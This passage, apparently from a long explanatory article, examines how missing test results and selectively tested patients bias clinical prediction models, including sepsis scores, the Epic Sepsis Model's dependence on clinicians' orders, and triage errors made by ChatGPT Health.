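Decision trees can handle a blank without filling it in. A tree splits patients into branches, for instance at a lactate of 2.25, and during training the algorithm sends the blanks down whichever branch reduces the prediction error most. In the invented hospital, 60 of the 1,000 tested patients deteriorated. Suppose that 24 of these were among 800 patients with a low lactate (3%) and 36 were among 200 with a high one (18%). Of the 1,000 untested patients, 28 deteriorated (2.8%), which is much closer to the low-lactate rate, so the algorithm sends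 them down the low-lactate branch. That branch then has 52 deteriorations among 1,800 patients, or 2.9%. The patient whose lactate of 4 was never measured goes down the same branch.

Digitale and colleagues think this approach may make predictions easier to interpret, because the model relies only on recorded values. A clinician who looks at the inputs will not find an invented lactate value, but will also not see that the software has grouped the patient with people whose lactate was low.

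### Bedside scores that give no points for an unmeasured item

Many bedside scores start at zero and add points for each abnormal finding, so an unmeasured item has the same effect on the score as a normal one.

The Phoenix Sepsis Score, the international standard for identifying sepsis in children, explicitly scores a missing test the same as a normal one. Schlapbach, Watson and colleagues (2024) state in *International Consensus Criteria for Pediatric Sepsis and Septic Shock*: "Unmeasured variables contribute no points to the score." They expect clinicians to decide which tests a child needs. A child with a suspected infection has sepsis if the score is at least 2, and septic shock if at least one of those points is for the heart and circulation. A lactate from 5 to 10.9 gives one such point, and a lactate of 11 or more gives two.

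Suppose a child has a suspected infection, a low platelet count (one point), a lactate of 6 and no other abnormal findings. If a laboratory measures the lactate, the child scores 2 and meets the criteria for septic shock. If nobody measures it, the child scores 1 and does not even meet the criteria for sepsis.

The rule exists because Schlapbach and colleagues wanted criteria that would work in hospitals with few resources, where a score that required every test would be useless. A fingertip oxygen reading can replace an arterial blood sample, and low blood pressure can give points for circulation when there is no lactate result. The criteria are also meant for identifying sepsis, and hospitals are supposed to use other procedures to screen for children who are getting worse.

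Still, the published figures are worrying. They cover children with a suspected infection during their first 24 hours in hospital:

| | Higher-resource hospitals | Lower-resource hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Children who died in hospital | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| Children with a score of 2 or more | 7.1% | 5.4% |
| Deaths among children with a score below 2 | 323 of 134,136 (0.24%) | 575 of 27,056 (2.1%) |
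| Share of all deaths that were in children with a score below 2 | 31% | 57% |

The last two rows come from subtracting the published counts. In lower-resource hospitals, children died five times as often, yet fewer of them reached 2 points, and most of the deaths were among those who did not. This is what one would expect if unmeasured items were keeping sick children's scores low, but missing tests cannot be the whole explanation. Some of these children may have deteriorated after the first day, and some may have died for lack of treatment. The score also gives points for treatments. A child can get more than one point for breathing only while on a ventilator, so the hospital must have one.

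For adults, the standard scale is the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which gives 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems. *The SOFA score* reports that the scale's original developers replaced a single missing value with an average of earlier ones. Another group averaged the values before and after the gap, which a live system cannot do because the later value does not exist yet. Ranzani, Singer and colleagues (2025) updated the scale in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, using data from 3.34 million intensive care stays, and filled the gaps mainly with normal values. The new version also has explicit rules for missing values, one of which allows users, in some circumstances, to assume that an unrecorded coma score is normal. A commentary, *SOFA-2 represents meaningful progress*, welcomes these rules as a step towards consistent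 scoring.

### Evidence in favour of simple methods

Assuming a normal result would be easy to dismiss if it made predictions worse. Several comparisons have found that it makes them better.

The largest of these is Sun's study of 105,198 admissions to Duke University Hospital. The models predicted whether a patient on an ordinary ward would die or need intensive care in the next 12 hours, and 4.7% of the patients did at some point in their first week. Of the 12 laboratory tests the models used, five were routine and missing about half the time, and the other seven, including lactate, were missing about 90% of the time. Sun tested each method of filling blanks on three types of model. Carrying old results forward and filling the remaining blanks with normal values worked best for the two types that used a single snapshot of the patient, a logistic regression and a simple neural network. Estimating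 the missing results from other variables worked worst for all three.

The third type, a neural network that uses the whole sequence of a patient's measurements, predicted better than the other two. It predicted best with the "unknown" category and the missingness embedding, not with normal values, and carrying results forward tended to make its predictions worse. But all the best-performing methods treated a blank as something different from a result lost at random.

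*Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score* reports similar evidence for the new SOFA scale. The liver item was missing for 27.7% of patients on the first day. The score separated survivors from non-survivors better when missing values were filled with the patient's earlier value, or a normal value if there was none, than when they were filled by multiple imputation.

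Gao and colleagues compared methods for handling missing values on 30,862 periods with a central line at University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium. Their model predicted, each day, the risk of a bloodstream infection within a week. Missingness indicators did best, with an average AUC of up to 0.782. Filling blanks with the median or the most common value reached 0.776, and estimating them by regression reached 0.768. Adding indicators improved all the other methods, but the best combination reached only 0.783. Handling blanks with indicators also took the least computing time. Gao and colleagues still advise caution, because the meaning of a blank can change when hospital practice does. Their outcome counts only laboratory-confirmed infections, so it misses infected patients who had no culture, as the sepsis labels do.

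Digitale and colleagues built a dataset without gaps from 1,220 periods in which children were on a ventilator, deleted values from it in 15 different ways and compared six methods of handling the missing values. One task was to predict whether a child would be successfully off the ventilator 12 hours later. Carrying the last value forward was generally best, although multiple imputation with a random forest had a higher AUC when fewer values were missing. A tree model that handled blanks by itself did almost as well with much less computation. Filling gaps with the average gave the least accurate values but fairly good predictions, possibly because a tree model can separate a number that keeps recurring from the others, so that it serves as a sign that the value was missing.

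Digitale and colleagues left out missingness indicators because other researchers had warned that these can become unreliable when clinical practice changes. Comparing their study with the Belgian one therefore cannot show whether indicators work better than carrying values forward.

### Good average accuracy with dangerous errors

These comparisons rank methods by their performance over all patients, so a method can rank first even if it performs poorly for the few who needed a test and could not get one.

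Suppose 400 patients in a hospital deteriorate, and 16 of them could not be tested. The AUC is the share of well patients who score lower than a deteriorating patient, averaged over the 400. Say that when developers estimate missing results from vital signs, both the tested and the untested patients outrank 82% of well patients on average, so the AUC is 0.82. Say that when developers fill in normal values instead, the 384 tested patients outrank 85% of well patients on average, but the 16 untested patients outrank only 20%. The AUC is then 0.96 × 0.85 + 0.04 × 0.20 = 0.824. Filling in normal values gives the higher AUC, even though it ranks the 16 untested patients much worse than chance. The difference of 0.004 is close to the 0.006 difference between indicators and medians in Leuven.

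In the Duke data, 40% of the patients who deteriorated had at least one lactate result during the period studied, compared with 14% of the others. This means that about 3.4% of the patients without a lactate result deteriorated, compared with 12.1% of those with one. Filling the blanks with a normal value therefore moves the scores in the right direction for most people. But about 3,000 of the 5,011 patients who deteriorated had no lactate result, and this method would give all of them a normal one. Many may have had a normal lactate, and other inputs may have shown that the rest were at risk. Sun's comparison cannot show how often that happened, because it uses only the AUC and does not report results separately for patients who never had the test.

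Researchers can test a method of filling in missing values by deleting known values and comparing the method's estimates with the originals, but most delete the values at random. *Prediction Pipeline Selection for Incomplete Clinical Data via Missingness Fingerprints* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 46 studies of imputation in health records, 63% of which simulated values that were missing completely at random.

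Deleting test results at random removes the link in dispute, between a patient's condition and whether a result is missing. Patients with deleted values are, on average, the same as patients who keep theirs, so a missingness indicator looks useless. Filling the gaps with normal values looks worse than it would on a real ward, because the deleted results are as abnormal as the rest. Random deletion also leaves out the dangerous case, a patient who could not be tested. Unlike that patient, one with a deleted lactate of 4 had a clinician who thought the test worthwhile, and may have received different care because of the result.

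Deleting values according to a rule is better, but the result then depends on the rule. *A New Insight Into Missing Data in Intensive Care Unit Patient Profiles* cites a simulation by Gorelick in which assuming normal values caused substantial bias when many values were missing. Digitale and colleagues, by contrast, found that it mattered little whether they deleted values at random or according to the hidden values, and that the amount they deleted mattered more.

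Their result is reassuring for intensive care, where staff repeat the same measurements, but it is weaker evidence about triage. Digitale and colleagues built a dataset without gaps by filling the real ones, mostly by drawing a line between the measurements before and after. They concede that this may have favoured carrying values forward, although that method also did well on values that staff had actually measured. Only 1.4% of the entries were for variables never measured in that child. Patients with no earlier results who arrive at a clinic without a laboratory have almost no counterpart in such data.

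## How untested patients are recorded as healthy

Many of the conditions that triage models predict enter the record only when a test finds them. A patient who never had the test appears in the training data as healthy, and the model learns to give low scores to similar patients. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) gave an early warning about this kind of problem in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* They argued that algorithms trained on health data can reproduce and even magnify existing errors, because the data measure both outcomes and inputs imperfectly.

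### Sepsis and infection as labels

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a definition of sepsis for counting cases from electronic health records. CLIF, an open-source data format for intensive care, includes a procedure that applies it. The definition requires a presumed serious infection, which means a blood culture and normally at least four days of antibiotics, and signs of organ failure within two calendar days of the culture. These signs include a doubling of creatinine (a kidney marker), high bilirubin, low platelets, raised lactate and a new drug to support blood pressure.

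Under the definition Tuttle and colleagues used, a patient without a culture cannot count as having sepsis. Even with a culture, a patient may not meet the organ failure criterion if there is no creatinine, bilirubin, platelet or lactate result.

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens report in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) that many sepsis models use labels of this type, as do models that predict infections caught in hospital, such as *Clostridium difficile* and MRSA. In the Boston hospital records they examined, only 13% to 15% of admissions included a blood culture, depending on the patients' race. A label that requires a culture would therefore mark about 85% of these admissions as negative, regardless of the patients' condition. Most of these patients surely did not have sepsis, but the few who did would be wrongly labeled as negative.

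### The recorded label as a product

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, write the labelling rule as a multiplication:

recorded label = true outcome × tested

Each term is 0 or 1. An ill patient who had the test is labelled 1 × 1 = 1. An ill patient who did not have it is labelled 1 × 0 = 0, the same as a healthy patient. The rule assumes a perfectly accurate test. In practice, a false negative would also lead to an ill patient being labelled 0.

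A model trained on these labels estimates how often patients with certain recorded data (X) have a label of 1:

P(recorded label = 1 | X) = P(ill | X) × P(tested | ill, X)

The last factor is the share of ill patients with those data who had the test. Suppose that, among patients with the same recorded data, clinicians test the ill and the well equally often. Then this factor is simply the chance of a test, and the formula becomes:

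learned risk = true risk × chance of a test

The assumption is that the true outcomes of untested patients are missing at random. It fails if clinicians act on information that is not in the record. For example, half of the patients whose recorded data imply a 10% risk might have the test. Under the assumption, the model learns a risk of 5% for this group. If clinicians can see which patients look ill and test 80% of those who have the condition, the model learns 8%, which is closer to the true 10%. If the sickest patients cannot reach a laboratory, and only 30% of those who have the condition are tested, it learns 3%.

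*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that an analyst could correct the bias by adjusting for every factor that influenced both testing and the outcome, but cannot adjust for a factor that nobody recorded.

### Equal risks learned as 9% and 6%

Groups A and B each contain 1,000 patients, and 100 in each group have the condition. Clinicians test 90 of the ill patients in Group A and 60 of those in Group B.

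| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True cases | 100 | 100 |
| Cases with a test | 90 | 60 |
| True risk | 10% | 10% |
| Risk the model learns | 9% | 6% |

In a queue ordered by score, patients in Group B wait behind patients in Group A who have the same risk. More data would not help, because a million patients in each group would only make the model's estimates of 9% and 6% more precise.

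The model may be able to tell the groups apart from a postcode, a clinic code or a typical set of earlier diagnoses, even if no input names the group. If nothing in the data separates the groups, the model predicts the same 7.5% for everyone, which is too low for both groups.

### A sensitivity of 90% on the record and 60% in truth

Developers normally validate a model on patients it has not seen before, but those patients' labels come from the same rule. Suppose the model flags 54 of Group B's 60 recorded cases and 6 of its 40 unrecorded ones:

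| Cases in Group B | Number | Flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Unrecorded | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| All | 100 | 60 | 60% |

An evaluator sees only the first row. A gap this wide is plausible because the unrecorded cases tend to lack the signs that lead clinicians to test, and the model has learned to treat patients without those signs as healthy.

The model's calibration also looks perfect, because it predicts an average risk of 6% for Group B and 6% of the group have a positive label. The 6 unrecorded cases that it flagged count as false alarms, so if it flagged 120 patients in all, the record shows 54 correct flags (45%) when there were really 60 (50%). A developer who adjusts the model to reduce false alarms may remove some of its correct flags.

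Validating the model only on tested patients still gives a sensitivity of 90%, because all 60 recorded cases had been tested. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) warns that performance measured in patients with laboratory orders may not reflect performance in the wider population where a hospital uses the model.

Sensitivity is especially hard to recover because its denominator is the number of true cases. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) points out that data with selectively observed outcomes do not determine such measures without further assumptions. Even an evaluator who knew that Group B had 40 unrecorded cases could say only that the sensitivity was between 54% (if the model flagged none of them) and 94% (if it flagged all of them).

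### Disparate censorship and undertesting

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens studied when unequal testing makes a predictive model work less well for one group than for another. Their causal model has five variables: the patient's group, the recorded characteristics, whether the patient was tested, the true outcome and the recorded label. The group and the characteristics influence whether the patient is tested, and the true outcome and testing together determine the label. In this causal model, the characteristics include every direct cause of the illness, so clinicians have no relevant information that the predictive model lacks.

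Chang and colleagues define disparate censorship as a difference in overall testing rates, P₀(t) ≠ P₁(t), where t means that a patient had the test and the subscripts denote the groups. Undertesting compares patients at the same risk r. Group 1 is undertested relative to Group 0 if:

∫ max(0, P₀(t | r) − P₁(t | r)) dr > 0

Within some range of risk, patients in Group 1 get the test less often than equally sick patients in Group 0.

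Disparate censorship can occur even when equally sick patients are tested equally, and unequal testing of equally sick patients can occur without it. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 older patients, 300 of them at high risk, and 1,000 younger patients, 200 of them at high risk. If it tests all the high-risk patients and nobody else, the testing rates are 30% and 20%. This difference is disparate censorship, but nobody misses a test that an equally sick patient would get. If the hospital instead tests 200 high-risk patients in each age group, both rates are 20%, but a third of the high-risk older patients go untested while every high-risk younger patient is tested.

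Undertesting also causes no labeling errors if the patients who miss out on tests are all healthy. Chang and colleagues focus on undertesting that misses cases.

### Why the ranking can survive

Undertesting can lower a model's risk scores without changing how it ranks patients. Suppose patients with true risks of 5%, 20% and 60% are tested 20%, 50% and 90% of the time. The model learns risks of 1%, 10% and 54%. Every score is too low, but the order is right, so the AUC is unaffected. Chang and colleagues chose measures of ranking because clinicians with limited resources often treat the highest-ranked patients. But if a hospital instead flagged patients above a fixed threshold of 15%, it would miss those with a true risk of 20%, because the model scores them at 10%.

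The model can rank patients in the wrong order when the sicker ones are tested less often. If patients at 30% risk are tested 40% of the time and patients at 20% risk are tested 80% of the time, the model learns risks of 12% and 16%, so it ranks the sicker patients lower. If the testing rates are swapped, it learns 24% and 8%, which exaggerates the difference but still ranks the sicker patients higher.

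Chang and colleagues compare groups on two measures. One is the gap between the AUCs within each group. The other uses the cross-group AUC, the probability that a random ill patient from one group outranks a random well patient from the other. It should be the same in both directions, and the gap is the difference between them. They consider three settings:

| Recorded characteristics | Risk at the same characteristics | When the gaps disappear |
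|---|---|---|
| Same in both groups | Same | Always, even with undertesting |
| Different | Same | If the lower-risk group is undertested, or no cases are missed |
| Same | Different | If, within each group, clinicians test by the same signs that determine illness |

When the groups are alike in both respects, the model cannot tell them apart and treats them equally. It may still treat both badly.

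When groups differ only in their characteristics, the theorem depends on strong conditions. The recorded data must determine exactly who is ill. Clinicians must rank patients by the same score that determines illness, test everyone above their group's threshold and test a small random share of the rest. Risk scores must follow normal distributions with the same spread in both groups. Even then, the result holds only for suitable thresholds and in the limit of large samples.

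The proof shows why it matters whether the undertested group has lower or higher risk. At risk levels between the two groups' testing thresholds, clinicians test everyone in one group and almost nobody in the other, so the proportion of cases that go unrecorded depends on the undertested group's share of patients. If that group has lower risk, its share shrinks as risk rises, so a smaller proportion of cases goes unrecorded and the recorded risks stay in the right order. If it has higher risk, its share grows as risk rises, and the recorded risk can fall while the true risk increases.

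The theorem for groups whose risk differs even when patients have the same characteristics assumes "parallel boundaries", meaning that within each group, the line separating tested from untested patients runs parallel to the line separating the ill from the well. Clinicians may set the threshold for testing too high, as long as they weigh the signs correctly. The theorem also assumes that the model knows each patient's group.

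Triage for heart attacks can fail this way because symptoms can differ between women and men. Suppose that women with more familiar symptoms have a 10% risk of a heart attack and a 90% chance of being tested, while women with less familiar symptoms have a 20% risk and a 30% chance. Because untested women are recorded as healthy, the model learns risks of 9% and 6%, and ranks the women at greater risk lower.

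### What the simulations found

Chang and colleagues then simulated patients with ten characteristics each, so they could check models against true outcomes. Everyone with a risk score of at least 5 was ill. Simulated clinicians tested everyone whose score was above a threshold and 5% of the others. The researchers raised the threshold for one group in steps from 5 to 7. They trained models on 2,000 patients at a time and repeated each simulation 100 times.

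| Undertested group | Gap in AUC, threshold 5 → 7 | Gap in cross-group AUC, threshold 5 → 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk group | 0.007 → 0.050 | 0.039 → 0.166 |
| Lower-risk group | 0.007 → 0.010 | 0.039 → 0.057 |

The gaps grew much more when the higher-risk group was undertested, as the theory predicts. But the same rise in threshold also produced wrong labels for far more of that group's patients (68.3%) than of the lower-risk group's (26.1%). When the higher-risk group's threshold was 6.2, 37.7% of its labels were wrong and the gaps were 0.014 and 0.075. At 5.8, 14.5% were wrong and the gaps were 0.008 and 0.045. When the lower-risk group was undertested, its error rate and the gaps both fell between these values. Much of the difference therefore seems to come from the number of missed cases. Chang and colleagues give a similar explanation: most ill patients belong to the higher-risk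 group, so undertesting it misses more of them.

Undertesting one group of patients can also worsen a shared model's predictions for a fully tested group. When the higher-risk group was most heavily undertested, its AUC fell from 0.990 to 0.900, while the fully tested group's AUC fell further, from 0.983 to 0.850. The model probably applied what it had learned from the undertested patients' wrong labels to anyone with similar characteristics.

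In further simulations, the researchers rotated the boundary between ill and well patients so that illness depended on the characteristics differently in each group. Clinicians still chose whom to test by signs that fitted only one group. With a 90-degree rotation affecting four of the ten characteristics, the AUC gap was 0.062 at a testing threshold of 5 and 0.215 at 7.

Even without rotation, the gap in these simulations rose from 0.002 to 0.143. The boundaries were parallel, so the theorem implies there would be no gap with unlimited data. The gap probably arose because so few of the undertested group's cases were labeled positive that 2,000 patients were not enough to learn from. The theorem may therefore offer little reassurance to a hospital with a small dataset and severe undertesting.

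These simulations are a poor guide to the size of the problem in practice. In the higher-risk group, 68% of patients were ill but recorded as healthy, so at least 68% were ill. Most conditions that triage models predict are much rarer. Chang and colleagues also concede that it is unclear how far their assumptions about testing hold in real clinics. The simulations do show that which group is undertested, and which signs clinicians use to decide whom to test, can matter as much as the testing rate.

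### Why researchers accept the negative label

Researchers have practical reasons for labelling untested patients as healthy. Having clinicians review the charts of a large patient population can be too expensive. Training only on tested patients would discard most of the data. In the Boston records, for example, about 85% of admissions had no blood culture. A triage tool also has to score everyone, so a model trained only on tested patients may not work for most of the people it scores.

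The negative label is also usually correct. Group B has 940 patients with a negative label, and 900 of them are healthy. The other 40 have the disease, so about 4% of the negative labels are wrong, but these patients make up 40% of the cases.

Evidence for training models only on tested patients is mixed. In one simulation by Chang and Wiens, a quarter of the people had the test, and one group had half the other's rate of illness but was twice as likely to be tested. Models trained only on tested people reached a median AUC of 0.815, compared with 0.657 for models that counted everyone else as healthy. However, testing in this simulation depended only on recorded data, and training on tested patients gives the right answer under that condition.

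The advantage was less clear in a test on data from real patients. Chang and Wiens took 5,301 intensive care patients, about 90% of whom had had a blood culture, and treated their sepsis labels as true. They hid some of the labels by simulating different testing policies. A model trained on all the true labels had a median AUC of 0.633. Their method, which estimates the missing labels, reached 0.620. The other methods, including training only on tested patients, reached at most 0.593. Chang and Wiens concluded that extrapolating from tested to untested patients was harder here than in the simulation.

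*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that when clinicians agree certain patients never need the test, those patients never appear in the labelled data, so a model has to extrapolate from other patients to make predictions for them. If the clinicians are right, labelling these patients healthy is better than extrapolating.

### When training on tested patients reverses the ranking

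The strongest evidence for the researchers' worry comes from heart disease. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to predict from electrocardiograms (ECGs) who would need a stent or bypass surgery. They trained the models only on emergency patients who went on to have cardiac catheterisation, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. Among catheterised patients, the models' AUCs were 0.740 to 0.770. For patients who had neither catheterisation nor a stress test, the researchers checked the scores against major cardiac events in the next 30 days. The AUCs for this group were 0.381 to 0.478, which is worse than chance.

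In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients with a normal ECG have heart disease that the ECG does not show. Clinicians catheterise 80 of these 100 because their symptoms or blood tests are worrying, but only 90 of the 900 healthy patients. Of another 1,000 patients with an abnormal ECG, 300 have disease, and clinicians catheterise 90% of those with disease and 90% of those without.

| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
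|---|---|---|
| True cases | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |
| Learned from tested patients only | 80 of 170 (47%) | 270 of 900 (30%) |
| Learned with untested patients labelled healthy | 80 of 1,000 (8%) | 270 of 1,000 (27%) |
| True risk of untested patients | 20 of 830 (2.4%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

A model trained only on tested patients learns that a normal ECG signals higher risk than an abnormal one, because clinicians rarely catheterise a patient with a normal ECG unless they have another reason for concern, and that reason is not in the model's data. The common practice of labelling untested patients as healthy produces risk estimates that are slightly too low but in the right order. It is clearly better in this example because clinicians found most of the cases.

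In simulations by Schubert and colleagues, the model's ranking of untested patients reversed only when testing depended on information the model lacked and some cases could not be detected from the model's input. When testing depended entirely on that information, the AUC among untested patients fell below chance once these hidden cases made up about 35% to 40% of all cases.

The real data also show that training on tested patients can work. Every patient in the data from a Chinese hospital had had their arteries examined. Models trained on these patients to recognise certain kinds of heart attack ranked the same untested emergency patients quite well (AUC 0.680 to 0.709), but a model trained to recognise unstable angina, which may leave the ECG normal, had an AUC of 0.310. This pattern mostly fits the theory, but one of the successful models predicted a type of heart attack that can also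 occur with a normal ECG.

The emergency data are also evidence against assuming that untested patients are healthy. Major cardiac events followed 8,362 of the 65,854 untested visits (12.7%) within 30 days. That count is almost seven times the 1,210 among catheterised patients. These were not all missed diagnoses, because such events can have other causes and "untested" here means only that the patient had neither catheterisation nor a stress test. But a label that required catheterisation would have counted all of these visits as negative.

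The argument for labelling untested patients as healthy is therefore a sound objection to training only on tested patients, but it does not show that the labels are accurate. Its strength depends on how many ill patients clinicians find, which cannot be determined from the labels. If a hospital tests nearly everyone with the condition, labelling the rest as healthy misses few cases, but the same rule can miss a large share of them where the laboratory is often closed or patients cannot pay for tests.

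Labels such as death or transfer to intensive care, which eCARTv5 uses, do not depend on a test, but they change what the model predicts. A septic patient who recovers on the ward after prompt antibiotics counts as a negative. Treatment can also hide outcomes. If doctors withdraw life support after a cardiac arrest because they expect the patient not to recover, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes this as a problem with the same structure, in which the decision to treat determines whose recovery anyone can observe.

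## Triage before any results exist: hospital alerts and language models

Triage comes before testing, which can mislead even a model trained on accurate labels. When a patient arrives, every laboratory field for that visit is blank because nobody has yet decided whether to test, so the blanks carry no information. A model trained on later stages of hospital stays, when a blank usually meant that a clinician saw no need for the test, can therefore score the new patient's risk too low.

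Once clinicians start ordering tests, the score may rise because a doctor has ordered one. It then reflects what the doctor already suspects and gives no earlier warning.

### One patient, hour by hour

Suppose a hospital flags patients for sepsis at a risk of 10% and uses this invented formula, in which each item counts as 1 if present and 0 if not:

log-odds = −4 + 0.7 × fast pulse + 1.3 × lactate ordered + 1.5 × high lactate + 0.8 × antibiotics started

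A second version of the software leaves out the terms for the order and the antibiotics, and treats a blank lactate as normal.

| Time | Event | Lactate test | Score from pulse and result only | Score from the full formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | Patient arrives with a fast pulse | Not ordered | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 10:00 | Nurse notices confusion and calls a doctor | Not ordered | 3.6% | 3.6% |
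| 10:30 | Doctor orders lactate and a blood culture | Pending | 3.6% | 12% |
| 11:30 | Laboratory reports a high lactate | Resulted | 14% | 38% |
| 11:45 | Doctor starts antibiotics | Resulted | 14% | 57% |
| 13:00 | Patient meets the formal definition of sepsis | Resulted | 14% | 57% |

The lactate field is blank until 11:30. At 08:00 it is blank only because no doctor has seen the patient yet. By 10:30 a doctor has been worried enough to order the test, and the result is pending. The simpler version assumes a normal value at both times and gives the patient the same score at 10:30 as at 08:00.

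The full formula uses the order, so it flags the patient an hour earlier. The doctor already suspected something at 10:30, but an evaluator who counts every score up to 13:00 would still credit the formula with a warning two and a half hours before sepsis. The patient's highest score before the order was 3.6%, so an evaluator who counts only the scores before the order would record a miss.

A second patient has the same illness, but nobody notices this patient's confusion. Nobody orders a lactate test, and both versions stay at 3.6% all day, even though this patient needed the alert more than the first one did.

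### The Epic Sepsis Model at the University of Michigan

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model twice. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. They reported that the model predicted the onset of sepsis with an AUC of 0.63, substantially worse than its developer had claimed. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Epic disputed the study.

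The disagreement was partly about timing. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined the onset of sepsis differently, using billing codes alone. Billing codes normally show that a patient had sepsis during a stay, but not the hour it began, so an evaluator who relies on them cannot easily exclude scores that the model produced after the patient became septic.

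Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, excluded scores that came after clinicians had begun to act. They used 77,582 hospital stays from October 2018 to December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. The model was a logistic regression that produced a score every 20 minutes, and the hospital sent an alert at a score of 6 or more out of 100. The researchers treated an order for a lactate test, a blood culture, antibiotics or intravenous fluids as a sign that clinicians might suspect sepsis. In 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the definition. Lactate was the first of the four in 47.1% of them.

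For each stay, the researchers took the highest score before a cut-off and recalculated the model's accuracy with three different cut-offs:

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the definition and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

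In the last row, the model does no better than chance. About 5% of all stays involved sepsis, so flagging patients at random would have produced roughly the same share of correct alerts.

The AUC also varied with the type of order. It was 0.61 when the researchers counted only scores from before an order for fluids, but 0.53 when they counted only scores from before an order for a blood culture. Clinicians may order a culture when they strongly suspect sepsis, so the lower AUC would be expected if the model relied on their suspicion. Antibiotics were also one of the model's inputs, so its scores could directly reflect a decision to treat.

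### How much of the drop comes from following clinicians

The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 only partly reflects the model's reliance on clinicians. Any model finds sepsis harder to predict earlier, when less information is available. At the time of the first of the four orders, a septic patient's record typically contained 22 laboratory and medication orders, compared with 79 when the patient met the definition.

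To separate these effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, even though it had no data on orders. The Epic model's AUC fell by 0.15, compared with 0.09 for the simple model, so the harder task could explain more than half of the Epic model's drop. The remaining 0.06 roughly indicates how much the Epic model depended on what clinicians did.

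Using each stay's highest score may also have lowered both AUCs. Patients with sepsis typically met the definition 5 hours after admission, while those without sepsis typically stayed for 86 hours. If a patient without sepsis had none of the four orders, the highest score presumably came from the whole stay, so there was far more time for a high score to occur. This could explain how the AUC fell below 0.5. Lichtner lists continuous evaluation and a single prediction at a fixed time before onset as alternatives to using the highest score.

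The four orders are also imperfect signs that a doctor suspects sepsis. Doctors order lactate tests and fluids for other reasons too, so an alert that follows such an order could still give them new information. But counting every score up to the formal onset of sepsis is too generous. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey of 153 clinicians who read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition, a widely used standard. A score that rises an hour before the patient meets that definition therefore comes six hours after the clinicians would, on average, have started treatment.

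The Michigan results come from one hospital, and the two studies are not independent. The stays in the first ran from December 2018 to October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021), so they fall within the period of the second. But the model was of little use before clinicians acted, however much of the drop came from copying them. The simple model was hardly better than chance either, so predicting sepsis at that stage may be very difficult.

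### The current version

Epic released a second version of the model in November 2022. According to Dutta and colleagues, each health system trains this version on its own patients, using an ensemble of decision trees and the Sepsis-3 definition. The inputs still include laboratory values and the medicines staff have given, so a clinician's decision to treat could still raise the score.

The new version's published accuracy is higher. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 across 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems, though with many false alarms and large differences between institutions. These figures do not show that the new version identifies sepsis before clinicians do, because the old version also reached 0.87 in Michigan when researchers counted every score up to discharge. Tuttle and colleagues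 report that published AUCs for the old version range from 0.47 to 0.83, and the Michigan results show that the choice of cut-off time can produce a range that wide within one hospital. To compare the two versions fairly, researchers would have to recalculate the new version's accuracy using only scores from before the first relevant order.

### Language models have no blank field

An empty lactate field in a hospital record at least shows that the result is missing. A language model works from text, where nothing marks a finding that nobody mentioned. If a patient writes that they are wheezing but doesn't mention their oxygen level, the message doesn't show whether the level was normal or nobody measured it. The model can ask about the level, give advice that depends on it, or proceed as if it were normal.

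The test of ChatGPT Health introduced earlier gives some evidence on this, because the researchers wrote each of their 30 medical scenarios in two versions. One contained only symptoms and medical history. The other added objective findings (laboratory values, vital signs and examination results). The team presented each of the 60 cases under 16 conditions, producing 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and gender, whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care.

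ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of advice: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department. Half of the cases had a single correct level, which three physicians had set using clinical guidelines. For these cases, the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* gives the errors with and without objective findings:

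| Correct advice | Too urgent, with findings | Too urgent, without | Not urgent enough, with findings | Not urgent enough, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 34.4% | 95.3% | – | – |
| See a doctor within weeks | 0.0% | 1.6% | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 12.5% | 31.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Emergency department | – | – | 56.2% | 46.9% |

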